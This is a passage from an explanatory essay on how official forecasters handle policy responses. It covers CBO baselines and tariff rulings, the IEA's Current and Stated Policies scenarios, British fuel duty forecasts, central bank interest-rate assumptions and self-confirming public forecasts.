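| August 2025 | New tariffs | −$4 trillion |
| February 2026 | New tariffs | −$3 trillion |
| March 2026 | The court ruling | +$2 trillion |
| April 2026 | The ruling and replacement tariffs together (informal) | +$1.1 trillion |

The legal risk was already known in February because lower courts had ruled against the tariffs. On the day the outlook appeared, CRFB published an alternative projection in which the Supreme Court struck down many of the tariffs and Congress made the temporary parts of the 2025 act permanent and revived some health insurance subsidies. Under those assumptions, debt in 2036 was 131% of GDP instead of 120%. An expected-response baseline would have accounted for the possible ruling in advance. With a 50% chance of the government losing the case, for example, it would have added about $1 trillion to projected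 deficits. That projection would have been off by about $1 trillion whichever way the court ruled, while a baseline that ignored the case would be off by about $2 trillion if the government lost.

Two trillion dollars is about 4% of the GDP that the office projects for 2036. The rule that Social Security pays full benefits shifts the debt in that year by about twice as much, so it has a larger effect than the tariff changes.

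The president imposed the first replacement tariffs under section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows such tariffs for only 150 days. CRFB's *How Much Will Trump’s New 10% (or 15%) Tariffs Raise?* estimates that a 10% tariff would raise $35 billion over those 150 days, but $925 billion by 2036 if made permanent. The section 122 tariffs expired on 24 July 2026. The administration then imposed new ones under section 301 of the same act, and the office expects these to recover much of the lost revenue but not all of it, as the Chinese financial site 金融界 reported in *关税“回旋镖”重创财政！* (2026). A projection that assumed the tariffs would lapse without replacement, or continue unchanged, would have been wrong.

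By August the office had raised its estimate of the 2026 deficit from $1.9 trillion to $2.1 trillion. Tariff revenue was running about $250 billion below the February projection, and other revenue was about $50 billion above it. Customs officials had refunded about $100 billion of the roughly $166 billion they had collected under the emergency law, according to Inland News Today's *Deficit will be $200B more than initially anticipated* (2026).

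The office was still using its February baseline in October 2026, when it estimated that interest rates 1.5 percentage points higher than in that baseline would add $6 trillion to deficits through 2036 (EconoTimes, *Congressional Budget Office Puts Higher-Rate Deficit Cost at $6 Trillion*, 2026). The lost tariffs matter little to this estimate, because both projections include their revenue. They matter more to anyone who still quotes 120% of GDP as the outlook for 2036.

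## Current policies and stated policies: how official bodies tell them apart

The US Congressional Budget Office counts enacted laws and mostly ignores politicians' stated plans. Governments often announce energy policies years before they legislate for them, so an energy projection made this way would have a large gap. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, therefore publishes one scenario that leaves out planned policies and another that includes them. Evans and Nam (2025), in *IEA*, an article for the climate news site Carbon Brief, report that in the agency's 2025 outlook the world warms by 2.9°C by 2100 without the planned policies and by 2.5°C with them.

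### The agency's four scenarios

The agency presents its scenarios in the *World Energy Outlook*, which comes out every autumn. They all start from the same data and use the same assumptions about population and economic growth. Four of them differ in how much they assume governments will do:

- The Current Policies Scenario counts only laws and regulations already in place, even where a government has said that it will change them.
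- The Stated Policies Scenario adds policies that governments have formally tabled but not adopted, and official strategy documents that show where they are heading. The agency does not assume that every plan succeeds. It first considers whether markets, infrastructure and finance would allow it.
- The Announced Pledges Scenario assumes that every country meets all its energy and climate targets in full and on time, however unlikely that looks.
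- The Net Zero Emissions by 2050 Scenario shows what the world would have to do to limit warming to 1.5°C.

The IEA's *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage* (2025) classes the Current Policies and Stated Policies scenarios as "exploratory" because they start from policies and project the consequences. It classes Net Zero as "normative", meaning that the scenario is designed to meet a target. Announced Pledges combines the two approaches. It starts from national targets and projects the resulting global temperature, as an exploratory scenario would, but the IEA has to work backwards from each country's target to find a way of reaching it.

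The agency set the 1.5°C in the Net Zero scenario at the start, so the figure is not a finding, but the route to it is informative. In the 2024 version, warming peaked at just under 1.6°C before falling back. The peak rose to 1.65°C in the 2025 version because emissions had stayed high while the 2050 deadline had not moved. Getting back to 1.5°C by 2100 now also depends on removing carbon dioxide from the air with technologies unproven at large scale.

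The agency left Announced Pledges out of the 2025 outlook because many countries were late with their new climate targets. *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), from the research group Climate Action Tracker, offers a rough substitute. It projects 2.7°C of warming by 2100 under existing policies and 2.6°C if governments also meet their targets for 2030 and 2035. Adding their binding long-term targets lowers the projection to 2.1°C, and full delivery of every announced target, including net zero targets, lowers it to 1.9°C. The 2030 and 2035 targets make little difference, perhaps partly because some of them demand less than existing policies would deliver anyway, in which case the group uses the figure for existing policies.

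### Japanese cars after 2030

Many energy policies set a target for a particular year, so the IEA has to decide what to assume about later years. Its example is Japan's fuel-efficiency standards, which aim to cut the fuel use of new cars from about 5 litres per 100 km in 2016 to around 4 litres in 2030. Both exploratory scenarios assume that Japan meets this target.

| Fuel use of new cars in Japan (litres per 100 km) | 2016 | 2030 | 2050 |
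|---|---|---|---|
| Current Policies | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Stated Policies | 5 | 4 | 3 |

Under Current Policies, Japan keeps the standard in force after 2030 but never tightens it. Under Stated Policies, Japan continues to tighten it in line with its previous ambition. Someone who drove 10,000 km in a new car in 2050 would use 400 litres of fuel under Current Policies and 300 under Stated Policies.

The name "Stated Policies" is slightly misleading here, because the agency cites no Japanese plan to reach 3 litres by 2050. It assumes that the fall under the existing policy, about 1.6% a year from 2016 to 2030, continues at about 1.4% a year. This is a fairly plausible forecast of how a government will behave. The flat line under Current Policies is a stronger assumption than it looks, because Japan has been tightening its standards and would have to stop for twenty years.

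### Why the gap is not the effect of policy alone

The IEA changes its assumptions about technology as well as policy between the two scenarios, so the difference between 2.9°C and 2.5°C doesn't measure the effect of planned policies alone. It states that new technologies face lower barriers under Stated Policies than under Current Policies. These barriers include missing infrastructure, the cost of connecting wind and solar power to the grid, weak institutions and a shortage of finance.

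With two assumptions that can each take two values, there are four possible combinations. The two scenarios cover only two of them:

| | Higher technology barriers | Lower technology barriers |
|---|---|---|
| Existing policies only | 2.9°C (Current Policies) | No scenario |
| Planned policies as well | No scenario | 2.5°C (Stated Policies) |

To isolate the effect of policy, the agency would have to add the planned policies without changing the barriers. In a hypothetical example, if existing policies with lower barriers led to 2.7°C of warming, planned policies would account for 0.2°C of the gap and lower barriers for the other 0.2°C.

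Even that would not settle how much planned policies achieve, because their effect may depend on the barriers. A subsidy for electric cars does little if nobody builds chargers. With high barriers, planned policies might prevent only 0.1°C of warming, so the analyst would have to state which barriers the estimate assumes. The assumptions about policies and barriers also overlap, since governments pay for or regulate much of the infrastructure whose absence counts as a barrier.

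Readers can still use the temperatures to see what follows from each complete set of assumptions, but not to work out how much warming a list of pending bills would prevent.

### Why the agency rejects "business as usual"

IEA's *Global Energy and Climate Model* (2025) explicitly rejects the label "business as usual" for Current Policies. The scenario's name suggests that things carry on as they are, and American critics of the agency have called business as usual the "likely scenario". But new energy technologies are already spreading on a large scale because they are cheap and established policies support them. Business as usual would mean that this spread continues, and in some areas speeds up, whereas under Current Policies it slows down. Electric cars, for instance, never rise above their present low share of sales in India or the United States.

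The disagreement is about what stays constant. If a country installed 8 gigawatts of solar power two years ago and 10 last year, "as usual" could mean another 10 this year or another 25% rise, to 12.5. Over a few decades, these two readings lead to very different energy systems. The same label has caused trouble elsewhere in climate research, most famously with the high-emissions scenario RCP8.5.

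Current Policies does not describe a world without change either, as the 2025 projections show:

| | Current Policies | Stated Policies |
|---|---|---|
| Oil demand | Rises to 11% above the current level by 2050 | Peaks around 2030 |
| Gas demand | Rises to 31% above the current level by 2050 | Rises until 2035 |
| Coal demand | Falls to a fifth below the current level by 2050 | At or close to its peak now |
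| Renewables become the largest energy source | Before 2050 | By the early 2040s |
| Warming by 2100 | 2.9°C and still rising | 2.5°C |

Higher energy demand under Current Policies does not mean that people live better. The agency points out that people in this scenario drive somewhat less because prices are slightly higher, and need more energy to cool the same room because efficiency improves more slowly.

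### How Current Policies disappeared and came back

The Current Policies scenario was a regular part of the outlook until the agency dropped it in 2020. The agency now says it did so because the Covid pandemic had disrupted energy markets and policies were changing fast. According to Evans and Nam, it also said at the time that it was "difficult to imagine" such a pathway prevailing. These are separate objections, one that existing policies were too unsettled to serve as a starting point and the other that the scenario had become implausible.

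The agency brought the scenario back in November 2025, saying it was worth revisiting now that the world had come through both the pandemic and the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Fatih Birol, the agency's executive director, gave a different reason when he presented the outlook. He said that governments' policies now "diverge substantially" and that policymakers needed a framework, according to the magazine New Energy World.

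Evans and Nam attribute the return to pressure from the Trump administration. The United States provides 14% of the agency's budget. In July 2025 Politico had reported an intensifying American pressure campaign, and some Republicans complained that the agency was discouraging investment in fossil fuels by projecting that demand would soon peak. Axios' *Influential study sees momentum ebbing on cutting global CO2 emissions* (2025) mentions American threats to leave the agency.

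The official reason is not very convincing on its own. If turmoil was a reason to drop the scenario in 2020, it should have been one in 2026 too, when war in the Middle East caused what the agency calls the largest energy shock in history, but the agency kept the scenario. Birol's reason is better, because the United States had just cut its support for wind, solar and electric cars, and it had become riskier to assume that governments would carry out their plans. American pressure may well have decided the matter anyway. That would be a reason to worry about the agency's independence, but it wouldn't make the scenario less useful to someone who wants to know what happens if the plans fail.

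### Which scenario is more realistic?

The agency says neither scenario is a forecast, but people on both sides of the argument over fossil fuels treat them as rival forecasts. OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, said the return of Current Policies vindicated its view that no peak in oil demand is in sight. *The return of realism in global oil forecasts*, from the American energy think tank NCEA, argues that the agency's earlier outlooks all assumed countries would achieve their transition goals, and that none showed the path the world was on. The Institute for Energy Research, an American group that favours fossil fuels, blames Announced Pledges for unrealistic forecasts such as a peak in oil demand before 2030. It considers the Current Policies projection of 113 million barrels a day in 2050 closer to what other forecasters expect.

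These critics are right that governments abandon plans, but they overstate how much the agency had relied on promises. Stated Policies does not assume that countries reach their climate goals, and by 2024 it too showed oil demand peaking before 2030. Current Policies is also not especially close to other organisations' outlooks, at least on emissions. Resources for the Future's *Global Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) classes it as a "reference" scenario and finds that its emissions stay roughly level until 2050. In the reference scenarios from the oil companies Equinor, ExxonMobil and Total, emissions fall by 29%. They fall by only 6% in Stated Policies, which belongs to a supposedly more ambitious class called "evolving policies".

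Evans and Nam write that for Current Policies to come true, Japan and South Korea would have to fail to carry out their latest electricity plans, EU countries miss their dates for closing coal plants, and Brazil, Turkey and India fail to introduce their emissions trading schemes as planned. Dozens of governments would have to fall short in this way at the same time, and none could introduce new policies to make up for it. The climate think tank Ember calls even Stated Policies "a floor [and] not a ceiling" for clean technology, because it leaves out some announced commitments and the possibility that adoption grows exponentially.

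Much of this argument fails to separate policy from technology. Climate Action Tracker finds that governments' combined climate action has stalled for five years, with advances and reversals cancelling out. Its estimate of warming under existing policies is 2.7°C, the same as from 2021 to 2024, after a brief dip to 2.6°C. A forecast of no overall policy change would have been about right for those years, which supports the policy assumptions in Current Policies. But clean technology has recently spread faster than Current Policies assumes it will from now on, which supports the technology assumptions in Stated Policies. A sensible forecast might therefore combine existing policies with lower barriers to clean technology, which neither scenario does.

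The Current Policies scenario assumes that existing measures survive, so it is not a worst case. It leaves out both new laws and rollbacks after its cut-off date. A list of policies from 2024, for example, would have included American support for clean energy that was gone a year later.

The agency's latest outlook came out in November 2026. Evans (2026) reports in *IEA*, also for Carbon Brief, that its main scenarios changed little despite the energy crisis, and that the world is on course for at least 2.4°C of warming this century. The words "at least" suggest that this figure comes from Stated Policies, the lower of the two exploratory scenarios, which gave 2.4°C in 2024 and 2.5°C in 2025. Global carbon dioxide emissions may have peaked in 2025. In the Net Zero scenario, warming now peaks at 1.7°C and stays above 1.5°C for decades. The agency also added a case with a stronger response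 to the crisis than in its main scenarios.

### Two meanings of "current policy"

"Current policy" can mean different things in American budget papers and energy reports. In the debate over the 2025 tax act, the current-policy baseline assumed that tax cuts due to expire under existing law would continue. The International Energy Agency's Current Policies Scenario rests on enacted law, so its closest equivalent in American budgeting is usually the current-law baseline, despite the name.

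The resemblance breaks down over expiry dates. Under Current Policies, measures with an end date carry on after it at the same strength, as Japan's car standards do after 2030. If the agency had applied this rule to the American tax cuts of 2017, they would have continued, just as they did in the current-policy baseline. (Subsidies are less clear, because the agency also lists a lack of continued policy support among the things that slow new technologies in this scenario.)

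| | A measure that is due to expire | A new law that the government has only announced |
|---|---|---|
| US current-law baseline | Ends, with some exceptions | Does not count |
| US current-policy baseline | Continues | Does not count |
| The agency's Current Policies | Generally continues, but does not get stricter | Does not count |
| The agency's Stated Policies | Continues and gets stricter | Counts if the agency thinks it feasible |
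| UK budget forecast | Ends if the government says it will | Counts |

The British forecast is also a stated-policy baseline, but its forecasters must assume that the government will carry out its stated plans. They cannot discount a plan that looks unlikely to happen, as the agency can.

### British fuel duty

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) produces the official forecasts of Britain's public finances. Parliament requires it to base them on the government's stated policies and forbids it to consider alternatives, as the OBR's *Fuel duties* explains. Parliament also requires the OBR to point out risks to its forecasts, and fuel duty has been one of those risks for years.

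Fuel duty is a tax of 52.95p on each litre of petrol or diesel. The office expected it to raise £24 billion in 2025–26, or 1.9% of all government revenue. The government's stated policy is to raise the rate every year in line with the retail prices index (RPI), a measure of inflation. But no government has raised the main rate since 2011. The office's list of decisions shows that Coalition, Conservative and Labour governments cancelled 15 planned inflation-linked rises in a row between late 2012 and November 2025.

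In March 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine pushed up oil prices, the government also cut fuel duty by 5p from 57.95p. It called the cut a temporary, 12-month measure. Full Fact's *What is happening with fuel duty?* (2026) describes how both parties then kept extending it. In November 2025 the Labour government published a timetable for reversing the cut by 1p in September 2026, 2p in December and 2p in March 2027.

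The timetable lasted six months. On 20 May 2026 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, told Parliament that the rate would stay the same until the end of the year, according to RAC Foundation's *Fuel duty rise postponed* (2026). The September and December rises both moved to January. In the Budget of 28 October 2026, a new chancellor, John Healey, extended the freeze and the 5p cut until July 2027. Fuel was expensive again because of the war in the Middle East, and diesel was close to a record £2 a litre, according to City AM's *Budget 2026* (2026).

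| Date of announcement | When the 5p cut was supposed to end |
|---|---|
| March 2022 | Spring 2023 |
| March 2023 | Spring 2024 |
| March 2024 | Spring 2025 |
| October 2024 | Spring 2026 |
| November 2025 | In steps from September 2026 to March 2027 |
| May 2026 | In steps from January to March 2027 |
| October 2026 | Not before July 2027 |

So far, an official forecast that followed the government's stated policy would have been wrong every time about when the cut would end, while a current-policy baseline that left the rate at 52.95p would have been right.

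In November 2025 the office estimated that if the rate stayed at its current level, fuel duty would raise an average of £3.6 billion a year less than forecast between 2027–28 and 2030–31, or about 15% of what the tax brings in now. The 5p cut accounts for much of the shortfall. *Response to today's announcement on road and fuel taxation* (2026), from the Institute for Fiscal Studies, a British research institute, put the cost of making the cut permanent at about £2.3 billion a year by 2029–30. The delay announced in May cost only about £200 million, which helps to explain why short delays attract ministers.

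Business Motoring's *Autumn Budget 2025* (2025) quotes an estimate from the office that the duty freezes since 2010–11 have cost £120 billion. As with the American tax cuts, the size of that cost depends on the baseline. The £120 billion is the revenue that the Treasury would have collected from rises that never happened, so the freezes cost nothing when compared with an unchanged rate.

Under Parliament's rule, as under the American rules, official forecasters don't have to predict what politicians will decide. But the rule also gives chancellors a reason to promise tax rises that they may never carry out. They can cancel this year's rise and still count the revenue from all the later ones, which makes future deficits look smaller. A British government can make a tax cut look temporary just by stating that it intends to end it, while an American government has to write an expiry date into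 law.

An expected-response baseline would take the record of past freezes into account. If a forecaster gave a continued freeze a 90% chance and the full planned rises a 10% chance, expected revenue would be about £3.2 billion a year below the official forecast. The office cannot publish that as its central figure, but it reports the £3.6 billion annual shortfall under a continued freeze alongside its forecast, so readers can make the adjustment themselves.

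The office does sometimes have to anticipate a decision. Carbon Brief's *UK budget 2026* (2026) reports that the office's October forecast assumes the government will approve the Rosebank oilfield, although ministers have not yet decided. The office presumably had no stated policy to follow, and any forecast of oil revenue has to assume either that the field opens or that it doesn't.

Fuel duty is an extreme case and doesn't show that governments break most of their promises. Raising the tax annoys every driver, while the benefit to the public finances is spread thinly and arrives later. Some climate policies have the same weakness, especially those that raise prices at the pump. Others, such as a subsidy for a new factory, quickly gain supporters who want them to continue. To judge how far to trust a stated policy, a forecaster has to ask who will pay for it and what happened the last time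 the government promised it.

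## Projecting the response that is expected

An expected-response baseline weights each possible response to a danger by how likely it is. Three other kinds of projection also include a response, but they assume it with no estimate of how likely it is.

Suppose a government has announced that it will raise a town's dykes by 1 metre, while its engineers recommend 2 metres. An analyst also works out what would happen if a severe storm frightened the government into raising them by 3. With invented figures, the projections might look like this:

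| Projection | Assumed response | Flood damage (€ million a year) |
|---|---|---|
| No action | The dykes stay as they are | 100 |
| Stated policy | 1 metre | 40 |
| Recommended policy | 2 metres | 15 |
| Supposed extra response | 3 metres | 10 |
| Expected response | 50% chance of no change, 35% of 1 metre, 10% of 2 metres, 5% of 3 metres | 66 |

The expected-response figure is well above the stated-policy one because this forecaster thinks there is an even chance that the government will build nothing. A projection that allows for likely responses shows a smaller danger than a no-action projection, but it can still show a larger danger than the government's plans imply.

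The weights have to apply to the damage, not the height of the dykes. On average, the government raises the dykes by 0.7 metres. If damage falls steadily over the first metre, it would be €58 million with that increase, which is €8 million too low. Most of the reduction in damage comes from the first metre, so the chance that the government builds nothing adds more to the expected damage than the chance that it builds extra removes.

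### Central banks and their own interest rates

Central banks have had to think hard about this because they forecast a danger they are supposed to prevent: inflation that strays from its target, often 2%. They respond by setting the short-term interest rate. A higher rate slows spending and lowers inflation, but only after a year or two, so the bank needs a forecast, which depends on what the bank itself does in the meantime.

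Most banks have used one of three assumptions. In this invented example, the rate today is 4%:

| Assumed interest rate | Projected inflation in two years |
|---|---|
| Stays at 4% | 3.5% |
| Rises to 5%, as traders expect | 2.5% |
| Rises to 5.5%, as the bank itself expects | 2% |

A constant-rate projection is a no-action baseline because it leaves out the bank's future decisions. Svensson (2006) explains in *The instrument-rate projection under inflation targeting* that banks used it as a warning. If projected inflation was above target about two years ahead, as in the first row, the rate would eventually have to rise.

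But other prices already reflect what traders expect. If they expect a rate of 5%, the currency is probably stronger today than if they expected 4%, which makes imports cheaper. A bank that combines today's exchange rate with a constant 4% rate therefore includes a benefit from rate rises that its projection assumes won't happen. In the example, this might lower the 3.5% to 3.2%, which would be neither a forecast nor a correct account of what happens if the rate stays at 4%. Svensson adds that a bank using this assumption would not normally want anyone to believe it, since share, bond and house prices might then move sharply.

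The same mistake is possible with other dangers. A flood projection that holds dykes at their present height but values houses at today's prices may rest on inconsistent assumptions, because those prices may already reflect protection that buyers expect the government to build.

Assuming constant interest rates also causes problems over longer periods, because in most models inflation then rises or falls faster and faster. Goodhart (2005), in *The Interest Rate Conditioning Assumption*, reports that the Bank of England had to switch to a rule for setting rates in simulations that ran much beyond two years. He saw no practical problem with assuming constant rates in shorter simulations.

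Such a rule can itself be an assumption. Svensson notes that if the bank's economists estimate it from past decisions, the result shows "policy as usual". The projected rate then changes as it would have in similar conditions before, so what stays constant is the bank's way of responding to conditions, not the rate. The same ambiguity makes "business as usual" a troublesome label in energy projections.

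#### The path that traders expect

The Bank of England gave precedence to projections that assumed a constant interest rate from the end of 1992 until 2004, when it switched to the path implied by market interest rates. Goodhart, who had sat on the committee that sets the Bank's rate, saw the appeal of the market path, which was more credible than a constant rate and which the committee could use without agreeing on a path or committing itself to one.

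He also called the method "an incestuous exercise", because traders try to guess what the Bank will do, and the Bank then decides partly on the basis of their guess. In the extreme case, traders expect the Bank to cancel out every shock perfectly, so their inflation forecast always equals the target and nobody can learn anything about the shocks from it. The same problem arises with any danger that people expect someone to deal with completely. An expected-response baseline would be close to zero however large the danger was, so a low figure could mean either a small danger or a large one with a reliable response.

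Traders have also been rather bad at predicting interest rates. Goodhart found that for periods longer than a year, the market path missed the Bank's actual rate by more than the constant-rate assumption did. Taylor (2026), a current member of the committee, says in the speech *Central reservations* that the market path has been a very poor predictor in both Britain and the United States for at least 20 years.

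Part of the reason is that market rates include a risk premium, the extra return that investors want for taking on uncertainty, so the market path can be higher than the path those investors expect. Taylor argues that using this path as the expected response has distorted the Bank's recent forecasts. They assumed rates high enough to push inflation below 2% in the second and third years, yet they showed inflation close to target. To reconcile the two, the forecasts had to assume that households and firms would start spending more, which did not happen. He thinks this is part of why inflation was repeatedly lower than the Bank forecast from February 2025 to February 2026.

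In February 2026 the Bank of England still used the market path for its central forecast, which its *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) calls a "reasonable baseline" for what most of the committee thought likely if certain risks did not materialise. In April, with energy prices in turmoil because of the war in the Middle East, the Bank published three scenarios and no central forecast. The only other time in recent memory that it left out the forecast was May 2020, when it published a single pandemic scenario instead. According to Taylor, none of the April scenarios was meant as the best guess.

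#### The bank's own path

The bank's remaining option is to publish the path it expects to follow. New Zealand's central bank has done this since 1998, and Norway's followed, with bands to show the uncertainty. Goodhart (2009) noted that Sweden had joined them.

Svensson considers this the best assumption, because an unconditional forecast should use everything the forecaster knows, and a central bank knows its own intentions better than anyone else. He also thinks the whole path matters much more than today's rate, because people who take out mortgages or build factories care about rates over many years.

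Goodhart doubted that a committee could agree on a path for interest rates, since its members already found it hard to agree on the rate until their next meeting. New Zealand avoided this problem because its governor was personally responsible for the decision. Goodhart also reported a widespread fear among central bankers that the public would take a published path as a promise and accuse them of breaking it when circumstances changed. Svensson replied that committees already agreed on paths for inflation and output, and that New Zealand had experienced few problems.

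In theory, then, the bank's own path should give the most accurate forecasts and a constant rate the least accurate. *The Empirical (Ir)Relevance of the Interest Rate Assumption for Central Bank Forecasts* tested this ranking on forecasts by the Bank of England and the Banco do Brasil and found hardly any significant differences in accuracy for interest rates, inflation or growth. This gives little support to expected-response baselines, but the result may not carry over to dangers like coastal flooding. An error of one percentage point in the rate path usually changes inflation much less than other surprises do, while raising the dykes cuts Europe's projected flood damage by a factor of about ten.

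### "Appropriate" policy at the Federal Reserve

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, publishes projections based on the policies its policymakers recommend. Each policymaker projects growth, unemployment and inflation assuming that interest rates follow the path he or she considers "appropriate", meaning the one most likely to achieve the Fed's goals. That path may differ from the one he or she expects the Fed to take.

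Suppose one policymaker thinks that a 3% interest rate would bring inflation to 2%, and a colleague thinks it would take 5%. Both project inflation of 2%, because each assumes that the Fed will set the rate that he or she prefers, even though at least one of them expects to be outvoted. Their disagreement about how serious the problem is appears only in the interest rates they recommend.

When a committee chooses a path and intends to follow it, the policy it recommends is also the one it expects, which is why Svensson can treat the best plan as the best forecast. The two can differ for anyone who does not control the response, such as a committee member in the minority or a scientist advising a government. That person can say how much danger would remain if people took the advice, but has to estimate separately whether they will.

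### The energy agency's Additional Response Case

In 2026 the war in the Middle East disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas. The International Energy Agency added an Additional Response Case to that year's outlook, in which governments react by speeding up electrification, energy efficiency and the switch away from imported fuels. According to a Reuters report, The Jerusalem Post's *Iran war could slash global oil demand by over 4% by 2035*, the results compare with stated policies like this:

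| | Stated Policies | Additional Response Case |
|---|---|---|
| Oil demand in 2035 (million barrels a day) | Just over 101 | 97 |
| Gas demand | – | More than 300 billion cubic metres lower |

Oil demand in the new case continues to fall, to 85 million barrels a day by 2050. The need for oil from the strait falls much faster, from 20 million barrels a day before the crisis to below 2 million by 2035, according to Headwaters Wire's *IEA says Hormuz crisis likely to leave lasting marks on energy sector* (2026).

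The 97 million barrels is the agency's projection for a case in which the threat to shipping is prolonged and governments respond strongly to it. The agency assumes both conditions and does not say how likely either is. IEA's *Potential additional responses* (2026), the chapter on this case, calls the response "additional" because it comes on top of the policies that governments have already developed. Fatih Birol, the agency's head, expects lasting change and told Reuters that the energy world would "never be the same again", but that does not mean he expects this particular response.

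To turn the case into an expected-response baseline, a reader would have to supply probabilities. For example, if there is a 50% chance that the threat lasts, and a 50% chance that governments then react this strongly, the case has a 25% chance of happening. If stated policies hold in the other 75%, expected oil demand in 2035 is about 100.3 million barrels a day. A fuller calculation would also include the chance that governments do less than they have stated.

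The warming of "at least" 2.4°C that Evans reports from the 2026 outlook may also assume the additional response in the new case. It looked like a result for stated policies, but it falls below the range of 2.5°C to 2.9°C that Headwaters Wire gives for stated and current policies.

### When the forecast changes the response

Readers of the Bank of England's forecast face what Taylor calls a "convoluted fixed-point problem". If the forecast shows inflation missing the target under the market path for interest rates, the Bank will probably not follow that path, so readers have to work out a different one, which in turn changes the forecast. The same loop can arise with any published forecast of a danger that people can act to reduce.

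Suppose the risk of a catastrophe is 40% without a response and 5% with one. Suppose also that the chance of a response is twice the risk that an official forecaster publishes, up to 100%.

| Published risk | Chance of a response | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 80% | 12% |
| 12% | 24% | 31.6% |
| 23.5% | 47% | 23.5% |
| 50% or more | 100% | 5% |

If the forecaster publishes the no-action figure of 40%, people will probably respond, and the risk falls to 12%. If the forecaster then corrects the figure to 12%, most of the pressure to respond disappears and the risk goes back up to about 32%. The published figure matches the resulting risk only at about 23.5%, the solution of *p* = 40% − 35% × 2*p*, where 2*p* is the probability of a response and 35 percentage points is how much a response reduces the risk.

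Economists worked out in the 1950s when a public forecast can be correct even though people respond to it. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, studied forecasts of a commodity's price. If the forecast influences the price producers expect, it can also influence how much they supply, and so the price itself. In a paper published the same year, Herbert Simon considered polls that might change an election's result. Both papers, as Palacio-Vera (2023) explains in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, concluded that a correct public forecast exists if the outcome stays within fixed limits and depends continuously on the forecast, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

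A forecast of a single risk can be correct even when people respond to it, as long as the actual risk doesn't jump as the published figure changes. If the forecaster publishes 0%, the actual risk can't be lower, and at 100% it can't be higher. So as the published figure rises from 0% to 100%, the actual risk starts at or above it and ends at or below it, and without a jump the two must be equal somewhere. In the stylised Covid example by Boeken and colleagues, no forecast could be correct because the actual risk jumped from 100% to zero once the published figure passed 50%. A single official with a fixed threshold can cause such a jump, but it is less likely in a population where some people react early and others late.

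This guarantee does not cover every kind of forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, continued the work with a model of a whole economy under uncertainty. He found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

Even when a self-confirming figure exists, the forecaster may not be able to find it. Palacio-Vera points out that finding it requires knowing exactly how people will react, including how far they believe the forecast. If the forecaster in the example thinks the chance of a response equals the published risk, when it is actually twice as high, they will calculate a figure of 29.6%, and publishing it will produce an actual risk of about 19%.

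Trial and error can help if people don't react too strongly. After publishing 40%, 12% and 32%, a forecaster who kept correcting the figure would get 18%, 27% and 21%, and slowly settle near 23.5%. But if the chance of a response is three times the published risk, the self-confirming figure is 19.5%, and a forecaster who starts from 40% never reaches it. They would publish 5%, then about 35%, and keep alternating between those two. Real forecasters also rarely get so many attempts at the same danger.

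In these examples a louder warning makes the catastrophe less likely. Palacio-Vera uses "hermits" for people who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, such as drivers who avoid a road because they expect everyone else to take it. "Trackers" do what they expect others to do, such as depositors in a bank run who withdraw their money because they think other depositors will. A forecast of a run can cause one if depositors believe it, and a forecast of calm can prevent one if they believe that instead. There may therefore be more than one self-confirming forecast, and a forecaster who picks one partly chooses the outcome.

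A self-confirming figure may not be the most useful one to publish either. Publishing 50% in the original example would guarantee a response and cut the risk to 5%, so a forecaster who cared only about preventing the catastrophe would exaggerate. That might work once, but Goodhart warned that a central bank's forecast would lose all credibility if people ever suspected the bank of manipulating it to move markets. The forecaster's warnings would presumably lose credibility in the same way.

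### Should officials predict politicians?

Critics of expected-response baselines argue that official forecasters should stay out of politics. Congress doesn't let its budget office predict legislation, partly for this reason, and forecasters who seem to be judging a government's plans can come under political attack. In July 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the International Energy Agency's modelling of a peak in fossil fuels "total nonsense" and said that the United States would either reform the agency or withdraw its support, according to The Irish Times' *Oil and gas demand to rise for 25 years without global change* (2025). The agency denied that American pressure led it to bring back its Current Policies Scenario. If scenarios that the agency says are not forecasts can cause this much anger, an official estimate of the chance that Congress repeals a particular law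 would cause more.

This is a good reason for a body that scores politicians' bills to use a fixed rule, but a weaker reason to leave the response out of a risk assessment altogether. A reader who needs a forecast will then have to guess the response, usually with less information than the officials had. Officials can give the risk under each response and let others estimate how likely each response is, roughly as the Bank of England does when it takes its interest-rate path from traders.

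Officials who base a projection on market expectations may still have to judge what they themselves will do. Goodhart quotes the economist Michael Woodford, who thought it was "not tenable" for the Bank's committee to avoid taking a view of its own future rates. If the path of rates that markets expect would lead to unacceptable inflation, the committee has to consider what it would do instead. A health ministry or flood agency faces the same judgement when it would carry out most of the response itself.

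### Does an expected rescue breed complacency?

If a published risk estimate already assumes a likely response, it may look low enough that the people who were supposed to respond relax. Goodhart's main argument for forecasts that assume a constant interest rate was based on a similar concern. The Bank of England's committee disliked publishing a forecast in which inflation missed its target two years ahead. If the forecast assumed a constant rate, the committee could avoid this only by changing the rate immediately. Goodhart blamed the high inflation of earlier decades mainly on governments and central banks doing "too little, too late", and valued any procedure that forced them to act promptly.

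His evidence comes from one small committee that published its own forecast and controlled the response, so it couldn't blame anyone else for a bad projection. When no single body controls a danger, an alarming no-action figure doesn't put the same pressure on anyone.

A correct self-confirming forecast already allows for complacency. When the published risk is 23.5%, the chance of a response is only 47%, and the calculation includes people who see the forecast and do nothing. But a minister who sees only the 23.5% can't tell that acting would cut the risk to 5%, or that failing to act would raise it to 40%. She might mistake it for the risk that remains after she acts. The complacency objection is therefore convincing against publishing an expected-response figure by itself, but much weaker if the 40% and the 5% are published with it.

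### Can anyone check the estimate?

Forecasters can check an estimate of the response for interest rates, despite the objection that nobody can. Goodhart and Taylor both compared the market path with what central banks later did, and found that it predicted their decisions poorly. Forecasters can make the same comparison for any decision that recurs regularly, such as a yearly tax rise or the renewal of an expiring programme.

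The expected response is harder to project for rare dangers. If a forecaster gives a 60% chance that governments will respond to a new hazard, and they don't respond, the forecaster may still have been right. The best available evidence is usually how governments reacted to similar hazards, but people will disagree about which hazards are similar.

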